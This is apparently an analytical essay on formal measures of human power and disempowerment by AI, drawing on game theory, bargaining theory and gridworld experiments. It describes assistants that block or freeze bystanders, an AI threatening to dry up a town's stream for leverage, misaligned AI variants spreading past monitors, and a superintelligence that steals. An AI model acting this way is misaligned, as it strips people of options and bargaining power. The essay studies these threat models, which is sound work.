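Each player's POWER depends only on how the other one plays. When the AI switches from always playing heads to playing randomly, its own POWER doesn't change, but the person's drops from 1 to 0. An observer would therefore detect this improvement in the AI's play by monitoring the person's POWER, but not by monitoring the AI's.

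The total is a poor goal, though. Two beginners at chess each have the power to win, because the best reply to a beginner's moves would beat them. As both improve, their combined POWER shrinks, but they don't seem worse off for playing better. The definition can also overstate people's power, because it assumes they reply perfectly to whatever the AI does. A person facing an AI that always plays heads has a POWER of 1 even if they haven't noticed the pattern and are losing half their rounds.

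Suppose instead that the person and the AI share the same payoff, and both win 1 when the coins match. If both always play heads, each has a POWER of 1, the most the game allows, and neither gains at the other's expense. But this depends on the players coordinating as well as having the same goal. If both toss their coins at random, neither can do better than 0 by changing their own play, so they are at an equilibrium where neither has any POWER. Stavrianos suspected that when all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as in their best case, but this example shows that can't be right for every way of playing.

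Stavrianos concludes more broadly from the constant-sum result that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and stop leaving opportunities for one another. This follows when agents compete over a fixed total, but not for the town, whose four decisions are separate from the AI's sixteen, or for Bales's medical researcher, who gains power by curing people.

### A maze with a stronger agent in it

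In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) studied the case between these extremes, where two agents have unrelated goals. One agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent learned first, while the AI agent moved at random, as if the AI had not been built yet. Harris and simonsdsuo then froze what the human agent had learned and trained the AI agent against it. They reasoned that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed from its perspective. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and averaged the future reward each agent could expect from each position.

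This is a harsher version of POWER than the one in the theorem. The AI pursues its own goals as well as it can, while the human agent keeps the habits that suited a world without the AI.

The agents shared a maze with 31 open cells. At first they could pass through each other and stand in the same cell, which makes 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions. One comparison used agents that barely looked ahead (a discount factor of 0.1) and two joint positions. The human agent was in the same cell with the same moves in both, but its POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where the AI had more moves. Across all 961 positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less.

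This result depends heavily on how the experiment assigned rewards, so it is less direct evidence than it appears that people lose when an AI's options grow and their own stay the same. Each joint position had its own random reward for each agent, so whenever the AI moved, every cell in the maze took on a new value for the human agent. Since the agents could walk through each other, this was the only way one could affect the other. The agents had "unrelated goals" in the sense that knowing one's goals revealed nothing about the other's, but each agent's reward still depended heavily on where the other stood, as if the value of the town's school depended on what the AI was doing at the far end of the region.

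In further runs, Harris and simonsdsuo barred the agents from occupying the same cell, so that they could get in each other's way. This weakened the conflict between short-sighted agents, from −0.54 to −0.45, because both did worse when next to each other and better when apart. It strengthened the conflict between far-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.99, from −0.32 to −0.45.

The reason was a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze. The AI had its highest POWER when the human agent was in that corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to trap it there. The human agent's POWER in the same cells was much lower than elsewhere. Signs of this appeared quite suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9, once the AI looked far enough ahead to benefit from a blockade.

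I put more weight on the corridor than on the correlations because the mechanism that causes harm there would also exist outside the maze.

Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, a handful out of hundreds of runs. The frozen human agent also makes the corridor look worse than it has to, since a person who saw the AI coming could walk out in time.

### Guaranteed options

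The human agent in the dead end is worse off as soon as the AI comes within reach of the exit, even if the AI then wanders away. To reflect this loss, the count has to include only guaranteed options, which are the outcomes a person can secure whatever the AI does. The "hostile" row of the table gives this count for the town.

Logicians have had a precise version of the idea for decades. In Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, a group of players is "alpha-effective" for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee that the result falls somewhere in that set. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, applies the same thinking to a person and an AI that gives advice. For any utility function u, which scores how good each result is, the person's guaranteed value is

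W = max min V

where V is the total score the person can expect, the maximum is over the person's plans and the minimum is over everything the AI might say. The person's power is the whole collection of these values, one for each u. In matching pennies the same calculation gives 0, because a person who plays at random can't do worse than break even on average, however clever the AI is. If the AI could see the coin first, the guarantee would be −1.

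In the town example, the number of outcomes the town can guarantee falls as the AI gains vetoes. With no veto, the town can guarantee all 16 outcomes. It can guarantee 8 if the AI can veto the dam, 4 if the AI can also veto the market, and 2 if the AI can also veto the school. Once the AI can also keep houses off the common, the town can guarantee only the present arrangement, because the AI can block the other 15 outcomes. This count doesn't require measuring the AI's 65,536 outcomes. A worst-case count reflects relative power, in the sense of who would prevail, through its effect on the weaker party.

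The count reflects only the AI's ability to obstruct the town, so it stays at 16 if the AI grows without gaining any way to do that. The designer doesn't need to know everything the AI can do, but they do need to know everything it could block, which may be hard to establish for a system more capable than they are.

Counting outcomes one at a time can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose an AI can block any one outcome, but only one. The town can't guarantee any single outcome, because the AI might block it, so the count is zero. Yet if the town can fall back on a second choice, then for any two outcomes, it can guarantee getting one of them. Pauly's definition covers this case because it is about sets of outcomes.

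A more common complaint is that the worst case is nearly always terrible. A taxi passenger can guarantee very little against a driver determined to go somewhere else, yet people take taxis without feeling powerless. Oberman deals with this by keeping two figures, the guarantee and a credit for how much better the person does against the AI's actual behaviour. A town whose AI can veto everything but never does has 0 bits guaranteed and 4 bits of credit, while a town whose AI has no veto has all 4 bits guaranteed and no credit. If the designer counts only what the AI is predicted to do, both towns have 4 bits.

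### What people expect the AI to do

People also act on their beliefs about the AI, and those beliefs affect what they achieve. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model, people expect the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out. They may be wrong, because the model calculates how often they succeed from what the AI actually does.

In the town whose AI has a veto but never uses it, someone who wants a dam expects a veto, so all 16 choices look equally hopeless. The model assumes that a person who sees no difference between the choices picks one at random, so the chance of picking the right one is 1/16. The same is true for the other fourteen outcomes that involve a change. Only a person who wants to keep things as they are is certain to succeed. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 1 + 15 × (1/16)² ≈ 1.06, which gives less than 0.1 bits. If the AI permanently gave up its veto, the town would have 4 bits,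 even though the AI would behave exactly as before.

Heitzig and Potham chose this pessimistic assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons properly or promising to respond to certain commands in certain ways. Each commitment removes something people would otherwise have to fear. The assumption isn't meant as a claim that people are really this pessimistic.

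In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham drop the pessimism and let the designer choose the model of human behaviour, which can include how people adapt to what they have seen the AI do. They don't assume that people give the best reply to the AI's plans, since people can't observe those plans. A town that has watched the AI leave its veto unused for years would build, so it would have about 4 bits of power. The two papers use nearly the same formula for individual power, but their results for this town differ by almost all of those 4 bits.

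Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write both empowerment and individual power as conditional on the AI's policy, its rule for choosing actions. They also describe a kind of AI behaviour that separates control from success. In the town, the AI could switch the results of votes so that a vote for the dam brings houses to the common, and so on through all 16 outcomes, with every vote leading to a different wrong result. The town's votes would still determine what happens, so its empowerment would be 4 bits, but townspeople who voted for what they wanted would never get it. They would recover their power only by working out the pattern, so here too the count depends on what they know about the AI.

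### When assistants get stronger

If an AI's growing strength reliably reduced other people's options, a count based on its actual behaviour would be enough to detect this. We can test this with Disempower-Grid, the collection of grid worlds behind the finding about bystanders and scarce meeting rooms.

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) began with four hand-made grids in which an assistant helped one simulated person, the user, while a bystander went about their own business. The two people weren't competing and could even stand on the same goal square at the same time. Still, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence under each of four rewards for increasing the user's control or choice. In one grid, it blocked a hallway with a box.

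In the revised version, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on five-by-five grids, 100 for each of four levels of capability. The weakest assistant could only push boxes next to it, and the next could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box at any time. The most capable could also freeze the bystander for three steps at any time. At each level, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They judged disempowerment against a reference assistant that acted at random.

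| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With the empowerment objective, the two most capable assistants disempowered the bystander least often, so harm doesn't rise steadily with capability. The fall from 56% to 31% is too large to be chance, though the rise from 43% to 56% could be. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to pick one that happens to hurt someone else.

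The objective mattered little for the two weaker assistants but a great deal for the strongest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to what each assistant assumed about the bystander. The goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removed that noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's prospects, so it had already allowed for those movements and had little to gain from stopping them.

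Counting guaranteed options would put the four levels in a different order. An assistant that can freeze the bystander repeatedly can stop them from ever moving, so the bystander can guarantee only the square they are on. By that count, the bottom row is as bad as possible in both columns. Yang and colleagues' figures for that row were 27% in one column, where they found the least harm, and 96% in the other. The 27% reflects what one assistant did after one training run, while the worst-case count includes what the bystander would be exposed to if the next assistant had a different objective.

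The percentages depend on two further assumptions about the assistant. To estimate someone's empowerment in a given position, the program simulates three steps in which everybody else, including the assistant, moves at random. If the assistant is standing in a doorway, the program therefore assumes it will probably move away. The estimate takes into account the positions the assistant has brought about, but not its intention to stay in them.

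The count also depends on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one of the layouts with the highest disempowerment, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant learned to leave the box alone because moving it never helped the user. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment. It would not count if the baseline were no assistant, because the bystander would have lost nothing.

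Yang and colleagues also tried to protect the bystander by rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering the goal. The ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Among those 106, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned significantly more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

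Yang and colleagues leave open whether that trade-off is fair, since the answer depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. They give the two people equal weight and point out that there is no correct way to set the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

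## Can an AI gain bargaining power while people's alternatives stay the same?

The town can settle its 16 outcomes alone, but it can get many other things only by reaching an agreement with the AI. The terms of that agreement can get worse for the town even if it can still settle all 16 outcomes alone.

Suppose the AI wants to cool its machines with water from the town's stream. An agreement would be worth 100 a year to the two together, and they could divide it however they like, because either can pay the other. Without an agreement, the town would make 20 a year from the stream, and the AI would make 20 a year by running its machines slowly. These two amounts are called the disagreement point.

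### Dividing the gains

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) analyses what two rational and equally skilled bargainers would agree on. It assumes that no other agreement would be better for both, that parties in symmetrical positions gain equally, and that ruling out agreements they wouldn't have chosen anyway makes no difference. If the units used to measure each party's gains don't matter either, the only rule that fits is that the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would get without an agreement.

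In the water deal, the surplus is 100 − 20 − 20 = 60. Gains of 30 each give a product of 900, while gains of 40 and 20 give only 800. So each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, and the town ends up with 20 + 30 = 50. *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) writes this solution in a form that makes the other side's alternative easy to see:

town's payoff = (S + d_town − d_AI) / 2

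Here S is the total to be divided and each d is a disagreement payoff.

Now the AI finds a better way to cool its machines with air, and its disagreement payoff rises from 20 to 60. The surplus shrinks to 20, so the town gets 20 + 10 = 30 and the AI gets 70. The town can still make 20 from its stream and refuse any offer. But it has lost 20 a year because the AI gained leverage by needing the agreement less.

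If the AI's progress also raises the total value of the agreement to 200, the surplus is 120 and the town gets 80. As long as the town's alternative stays the same, the town's payoff changes by half of (growth in the total − growth in the AI's disagreement payoff). The town therefore gains only if the total grows by more than the AI's disagreement payoff does. Here that payoff grew by 40, so the town needed a total above 140 to gain. At exactly 140, the town would still get 50, while the AI's payoff would have risen from 50 to 90.

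The equal split depends on both sides being equally able to wait. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) models haggling as a series of offers and counter-offers in which the more patient side gets more. If the town discounts the future at 10% a year and the AI at 5%, and offers follow each other quickly, the town gets a third of the surplus instead of half. That would reduce its original 50 to 40. If each side instead loses a fixed amount for every round of delay, the side that loses less gets all or nearly all of the surplus, even when the amounts are almost the same.

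### What the town can still afford

Suppose the town wants a school roof that costs 40. It can afford the roof with 50 but not with 30. In both cases, the town can still propose terms, sign or refuse an agreement, or use the stream itself, so a penalty based on the number of actions available to the town would be zero.

An accurate count of attainable goals would show the loss. If the town could choose one of five projects costing 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, it could afford any of the five under the first deal but only the three cheapest under the second. On Heitzig and Potham's scale, that is a fall from 2.3 bits to 1.6, provided the model of the AI's behaviour is up to date.

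Measuring only what the town can guarantee itself also misses the loss, because the town could never guarantee itself more than 20 without the AI's agreement. Whether the town's 30 counts as a loss depends on the baseline. If the AI did nothing, there would be no deal and the town would get 20, so 30 is an improvement. It is a loss only compared with the earlier deal, which gave the town 50 out of 100. To avoid a penalty based on that comparison, the AI would have to keep giving the town 50, leaving itself with 50, which is less than the 60 it could make without a deal.

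### Threats that nobody carries out

Nash's first paper assumed that neither party could affect the other without the other's consent. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example in which they can. Two hot-dog vendors work in a beach town with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. If both go to the beach, they make $300 and $100. If the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport, they make $600 and $80, which is the highest combined total. They agree to do this, and the first vendor pays the second $160, leaving them with $440 and $240. The second vendor can ask for so much because it could come to the beach and cost the first $300 a day.

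In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to cover threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. These commitments set the disagreement point, from which the parties then bargain.

In the earlier water deal, the total was 200 and the town got 80. Suppose the AI becomes able to dry up the stream by pumping groundwater, at no cost to itself. The town's disagreement payoff would fall from 20 to 0, so the town would get (200 + 0 − 60) / 2 = 70. The AI would get 130 without pumping any water.

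If pumping would reduce the AI's payoff by 10, its disagreement payoff would be 50 and the town would get 75. If pumping would reduce the AI's payoff by 20, the threat would gain the AI nothing, because it would hurt both sides equally. A threat improves the AI's terms only if it would hurt the town more than the AI.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes a game in which each of two players can guarantee itself an average of 0, and together they can make 3. But one player has a move that leaves it 1 ahead of its opponent, whatever the opponent does. If that player threatens to make this move, the paper's theory gives it 2 and its opponent 1. Two parties can therefore have unequal bargaining power even when they can guarantee themselves the same amount.

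They also calculate the value of being able to block other people. If a large population can produce nothing without a regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth about a quarter of everything produced. If the regulator would lose half as much as everyone else by blocking production for no good reason, the figure falls to about 6%. An AI that ran a region's electricity could be in a similar position. Laws that made it expensive to cut people off would weaken the AI's threat without removing its ability to do so.

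Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining games*, argued that a measure of power should include what A gives up to influence B and what B would lose by refusing, as well as how much A changes B's behaviour, which is all Dahl's measure considers. If the town is certain to sign the water deal with or without the threat, Dahl's probabilities are the same. But by refusing, the town would lose 80 − 20 = 60 without the threat and 70 − 0 = 70 with it.

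Nash's result requires the threats to be binding, and the AI's threat to dry up the stream might not be. Once talks had failed, the AI would gain nothing by carrying it out, so the town might not believe that it would. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can commit themselves in this way. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal repeatedly and can write contracts. The town and the AI are closer to that case because they have to share the stream year after year.

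A count of guaranteed options would reflect the AI's new ability immediately, because the amount the town can secure falls from 20 to 0. A count based on what the AI is expected to do would reflect it only if the town had a goal that required more than 70 and no more than 80.

### Alternatives that change nothing

The main objection to this arithmetic is that it may use the wrong disagreement point. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) derives Nash's solution from two models of haggling. In one, the parties settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. Both models treat the best offer elsewhere as an outside option, which a party can have only by leaving, rather than as the starting point for the split.

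According to the outside-option principle, such an alternative affects the split only when it beats the deal the party would otherwise expect. Suppose the town and the AI would split 100 equally, and the AI could move its machines to the coast and make 40 there. Leaving would give the AI 40 instead of 50, so the town can ignore the threat and the split stays equal. If the AI could make 60 at the coast, it would leave rather than accept 50, so the town has to offer it 60 and keeps 40.

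The result changes if the AI can use its alternative while the talks continue, as it can with air cooling. The AI then loses less with each month that passes without a deal, and the town's payoff falls as it does in Nash's formula. The table compares the two cases, with the town's alternative always at 20. In the last column, the AI also makes 20 while the talks continue.

| Total | AI's alternative | Town's payoff if the AI has the alternative during talks | Town's payoff if the AI has to leave to get it |
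|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 100 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

The outside-option principle protects the town only while the AI's alternative is modest. Once the AI can make 80 alone, there is no surplus left, and the town gets 20 in either case. The protection is also weaker if the AI is becoming more capable in general, because it will probably earn more while it waits as well as after it leaves.

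Experiments give some support to both columns. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that the outside option principle predicted outcomes well compared with the conventional method, which puts outside options straight into Nash's formula. In Anbarci and Feltovich's *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, people received fixed and unequal payoffs if they failed to agree. Outcomes varied with those payoffs. The two results are compatible because the second experiment concerned what people get when talks fail, not an offer they could leave to accept.

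But small changes to the rules can make an outside option matter. The principle assumes that a party must hear one more offer before leaving, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues describe a model of markets where people close binding deals quickly by telephone. In that model, a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, and "this is my final offer" may or may not be believable. They also call it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a somewhat different model and reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

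### When the AI no longer needs people

Bargaining theory doesn't guarantee that people do as well as they did before the AI existed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses this lack of a guarantee to test the hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. Mutualism here means both sides do better than they would without each other.

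In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI makes people's resources more productive, so they need fewer to be as well off as before. If resources become four times as productive, people need only a quarter as much. The AI produces more when it has more resources, but it reaches full productivity only if people get enough to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ (theta) of what it could with the same resources. θ ranges from 0, for an AI that depends on people completely, to 1, for an AI that doesn't need them.

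An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only in return for what they add to its output. They add a fraction 1 − θ, so it will give up at most that fraction of the resources. At θ = 0.6 it would give up as much as 40%, which is more than the quarter that people need to restore their former standard of living. At θ = 0.8 it would give up no more than 20%, which isn't enough. The AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, doesn't affect this limit. Doubling it doubles the AI's output both with and without people's help, so the fraction they add stays the same.

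Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people either what they would have if talks failed or the minimum that keeps them working, whichever is larger. Suppose this minimum is a tenth of the resources, and failed talks would halve people's payoff from 0.63 before the AI to 0.32, in the model's units. They would end up with 0.33, about half of what they started with, even if the AI couldn't produce anything without them.

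People also have leverage if they can make a breakdown damaging to the AI. Suppose a fully independent AI could produce 100 units of output and people could destroy 50 of them. The AI would give up as much as half of the resources to avoid a breakdown. If its potential output grew to 1,000 and the possible damage stayed at 50, it would give up at most 5%.

Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, people can impose relatively smaller costs on it, its bargaining power grows, and a breakdown hurts people more. If these assumptions hold, people eventually stay above their former standard only if the AI is aligned, which in the model means that it gives weight to people's payoff as well as its own goal. That weight must approach 1 (perfect alignment) if the value of extra resources to the AI keeps growing relative to their value to people.

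When resources are four times as productive in people's hands and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the required weight under the formula is 0.87 at an AI capability of 10 and more than 0.998 at 1,000. The exact figures depend on the choice of units. If people's productivity always equalled the AI's capability as it grew, the required weight would stay at 0.73. Mohseni accepts that growth can make people easier to satisfy in this way, but replies that an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them still has no reason to give up even a little to satisfy them.

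Alignment may not last either. If AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, less aligned variants will take over unless they face large enough penalties. For example, if aligned variants leave people a quarter of the resources, monitors that catch half of the misaligned variants have to take away at least half of what each caught variant holds.

But the conclusion that people end up worse off than before holds only if they lose something when talks fail. Mohseni agrees that if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, people keep at least their former standard. The town is in this position as long as its alternative stays at 20. An option penalty that really protected people's alternatives would therefore prevent the worst result in the model. But once the AI no longer needs the water, the town would still lose the other 30 it got from its first deal.

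The decline could also make people stop developments that could benefit everyone. Suppose the town can block an upgrade that would raise the total from 100 to 130 and the AI's disagreement payoff from 20 to 60. The town would then get 45 instead of 50, so it would block the upgrade. If the AI could bind itself in advance to give the town 55, both sides would be better off, with the AI getting 75. An ordinary promise would not be enough, because the AI could insist on giving only 45 once it had the upgrade. Mohseni recommends setting up binding commitments while people can still halt the transition, because they will have less leverage over the terms later.

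### Comparative advantage

A standard reply is that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in a day the AI can write 100 reports or repair 10 pumps, and a townsperson can write 1 report or repair 1 pump. The AI gives up 10 reports for each pump it repairs, while the townsperson gives up only 1. Both gain if the AI gives the townsperson between 1 and 10 reports for each pump the townsperson repairs. The townsperson is slower at both jobs but has a comparative advantage in repairing pumps, meaning they give up less other work for each one.

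The number of reports a repair earns still depends on what the AI can do for itself. If the two sides split the difference, a repair earns 5.5 reports. If the AI learns to repair 50 pumps a day, it gives up only 2 reports by doing a repair itself, so it won't offer more than that, and the midpoint falls to 1.5. The townsperson then earns almost three quarters less per repair, even though they are just as skilled as before. If the AI instead gets ten times better at writing reports, it gives up 100 reports by doing a repair itself, and the midpoint rises to 50.5. As in the water deal, people benefit when the AI improves at what it sells them and lose when it improves at what they sell to it.

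*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated economy in which all fourteen humans still have work after AI firms enter, but their wages fall. Specialists' wages drop from 4.15 to 2.90, and the wages of the people who coordinate them drop from 2.41 to 1.30, because AI firms expand output and push down its price. Cheaper output benefits buyers, so wages alone don't determine whether people are worse off overall. Elsewhere in the model, people can stay employed alongside AI that outperforms them, as long as their wages are low enough to compete with it and high enough to beat their outside option.

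Mohseni grants that comparative advantage means people still add something to production, but argues that what they add must also be worth more than the share they need, and that the AI must be unable to get it from someone else. If ten towns had similar streams and the AI needed only one, the towns would undercut one another until the one that got the contract made hardly more than the 20 it would have made without it. Whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere has the leverage, and that could be a small group whose interests differ from everyone else's.

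Competition among AIs works in people's favour. If several AIs bid for the town's water, they will raise their offers until the winner is no better off than it would be without the deal. The town then gets the full value of its water to the AIs, but that value shrinks as they come to need the water less. With a total of 100 and an alternative of 20 for each AI, the town would get 80, which is much better than 50. Once each AI's alternative reached 60, the town would get 40. The AIs might also not compete, particularly if they are copies of the same model or have the same operator.

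Trade also has to be more attractive to the AI than theft. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* models a superintelligence that can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them. It always steals any surplus that people produce to sell, so they do better to produce only what they need to live on unless it pays them in advance for more. It will pay in advance if it is patient enough. If trade is worth 10 to it and ignoring people is worth 6, it has to value a payoff in the next period at 60% or more of the same payoff now. If ignoring people becomes worth 9.5, the threshold rises to 95%. Trade therefore becomes harder to sustain as the superintelligence's alternative improves. Below the threshold, it ignores people, and they live at subsistence.

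Good institutions might prevent both theft and unfair terms. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which institutions keep the relationship reciprocal. Mohseni answers that someone has to enforce the rules after people have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces them, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. Building the constraint into the AI itself is a form of alignment.

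The case for good wages also requires AI to be scarce. The economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument Mohseni discusses, thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs alongside AI that is better at everything, because the supply of AI would be limited and reserved for more valuable work than repairing pumps. But Smith notes that if energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. The AI would then compete with the town for the energy the town lives on, and the town's alternative would no longer stay at 20.

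## What happens to options that depend on having more than others?

The town could lose many goods, including energy, land and time with the region's best surgeon, simply because another party can pay more for them. These are positional goods, meaning that their availability or worth to a person depends on how much that person has compared with others. A fall in the town's relative power can therefore also reduce what the town can bring about.

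### What makes a good positional

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never clearly defined it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes Hirsch to mean scarce goods whose supply, at least for some time, can't grow much, if at all, without a loss of quality. For example, there can be no new paintings by the Old Masters, and a quiet suburb would stop being quiet if builders added more houses. Since supply can't keep up with demand, access depends on how much people have of something else compared with others, usually money, or qualifications in the case of good jobs.

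Two later definitions are about value instead of supply. The economist Robert Frank calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind, as with a suit that looks shabby next to a better one. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its value depends on its owner's place in the distribution of that good. Their examples are education, legal representation and the means of political influence. A lawyer, for instance, may be no use to a client whose opponent has a better one.

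Tyssedal considers Hirsch's idea more basic, because people wouldn't need more education than other applicants if there were good jobs for everyone. Hirsch's idea also explains why people can lose out to a richer party without caring about status. Someone who wants a house by the lake so they can swim loses just as much when an AI buys the shore for its cooling pumps.

Scarce supply is a little different from a contest for a fixed prize. Several buyers can each get some land, energy or attention, and each portion is useful whatever the others get. An election, a lawsuit or an auction for a single item has one winner, and the loser's effort may bring nothing. Security is like such a contest, because a lock protects a house only if it is better than the burglar's tools. Competition for scarce goods is not always strictly zero-sum. Tyssedal points out that a suburb can usually take a few more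 houses without being spoiled.

### Ten plots by the lake

Suppose ten lakeside plots are on offer, and each party's chance of winning any one of them equals its share of total spending. Then

town's expected plots = 10 × town's spending / (town's spending + AI's spending)

The town spends 10. If the AI also spends 10, the town can expect 10 × 10/20 = 5 plots. If the AI spends 990, the town can expect 10 × 10/1,000 = 0.1 plots, even though it has the same budget and the same right to bid. The town would have to spend 110 to expect even one plot against the richer AI, and 990 to expect five.

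The town wouldn't benefit from putting all its money on one plot. If the AI spreads its 990 evenly across the plots, it has 99 on that one, and the town's chance of getting it is 10 in 109.

Some ways of counting options register this loss, and others don't.

| What is counted | AI spends 10 | AI spends 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts the town can bid | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Plots the town is certain to get | 0 | 0 |
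| Plots the town can expect | 5 | 0.1 |
| Town's chance of at least one plot | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| Town's empowerment over who gets the plots | 3.2 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Town's individual power, with "own a plot" as a seventeenth goal | 4.09 bits | 4.00 bits |

The empowerment figures are calculated assuming that the town can bid either 1 or nothing on each plot. They fall almost to zero because the town's bids hardly affect the result against the richer AI. The last row uses Heitzig and Potham's measure with an exponent of 2. This measure falls by less than a tenth of a bit because the lake is only one of seventeen goals.

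Counting certain outcomes doesn't show the loss, because the town was never certain of a plot. Oberman's version of the guarantee shows it by using the total a person can expect in the worst case. For the town, that total falls from 5 plots to 0.1 as soon as the AI has 990 to spend, even if the AI never bids.

The loss also depends on the baseline. If the AI had not bid, the town would have won all ten plots, so the town loses 5 plots when the AI spends 10 and 9.9 when it spends 990. But any human buyer who bid against the town would also leave it with fewer plots. If the AI lost points every time it outbid somebody, it could hardly buy anything that people also want.

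### When a smaller gap helps

Some philosophers think positional goods give us a reason to favour equality even if we don't value equality for its own sake. *Priority and Position* sets out the argument that anyone who cares about people's absolute well-being has a reason to equalise their shares of these goods. Brighouse and Swift go further and claim that taking a positional good from those who have the most of it benefits those who have less, at least in some respect.

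Tyssedal rejects that claim with an example of ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. If those three had less education, but more than everyone else, they would still get the jobs. If all ten had the same education, there would still be only three jobs, and employers would have to choose on some other basis.

Whether narrowing a gap helps therefore depends on how the contest turns resources into results. In the lakeside lottery, cutting the AI's spending from 990 to 90 would raise the town's expected plots from 0.1 to 1. But if a single plot went to the highest bidder, the AI would beat the town's bid of 10 as surely with 11 as with 990, so narrowing the gap wouldn't help the town unless the AI's advantage disappeared.

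Contests also waste resources. If the town and the AI each raise their spending from 10 to 100, they can still expect five plots each. Hirsch described the same waste in the job market, where people spend more years in education to get jobs that once required fewer.

### Shares of the long-run future

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) uses similar arithmetic in an argument about the distant future. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if it is useful for many different goals. The name comes from a proof in game theory, in which the first player can copy any winning strategy the second player might have.

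If people control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the people can split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can copy what the AI does. Together they should then expect 99% of the influence. If the shares were reversed, people should expect about 1%. On this view, suppose a town and an AI start out equally rich, and the AI becomes 99 times as rich while the town keeps everything it has. The town loses almost all its influence over the long-run future, because its share of their combined resources falls from a half to a hundredth.

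Christiano also says the assumption could fail because people may care less about the long term than an AI does, and so invest less in it. If the town and the AI each have 10, but the town uses half of its 10 to live well now, the town's share of long-run influence is 5/15, or a third. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI that doesn't change the basic dynamics. In the discussion of the post, he added that the assumption could also fail if people handed their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

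Wei Dai, who commented on the post, replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Dai also objected that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that people would have their own AI, which would know as much as unaligned AIs about which resources would be useful. The assumption therefore depends on people having capable AI that works for them, and even then they would only keep the share they started with.

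### Wages and the price of land

Several economic models examine what people could afford if AI needed the same land, energy or computing power. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

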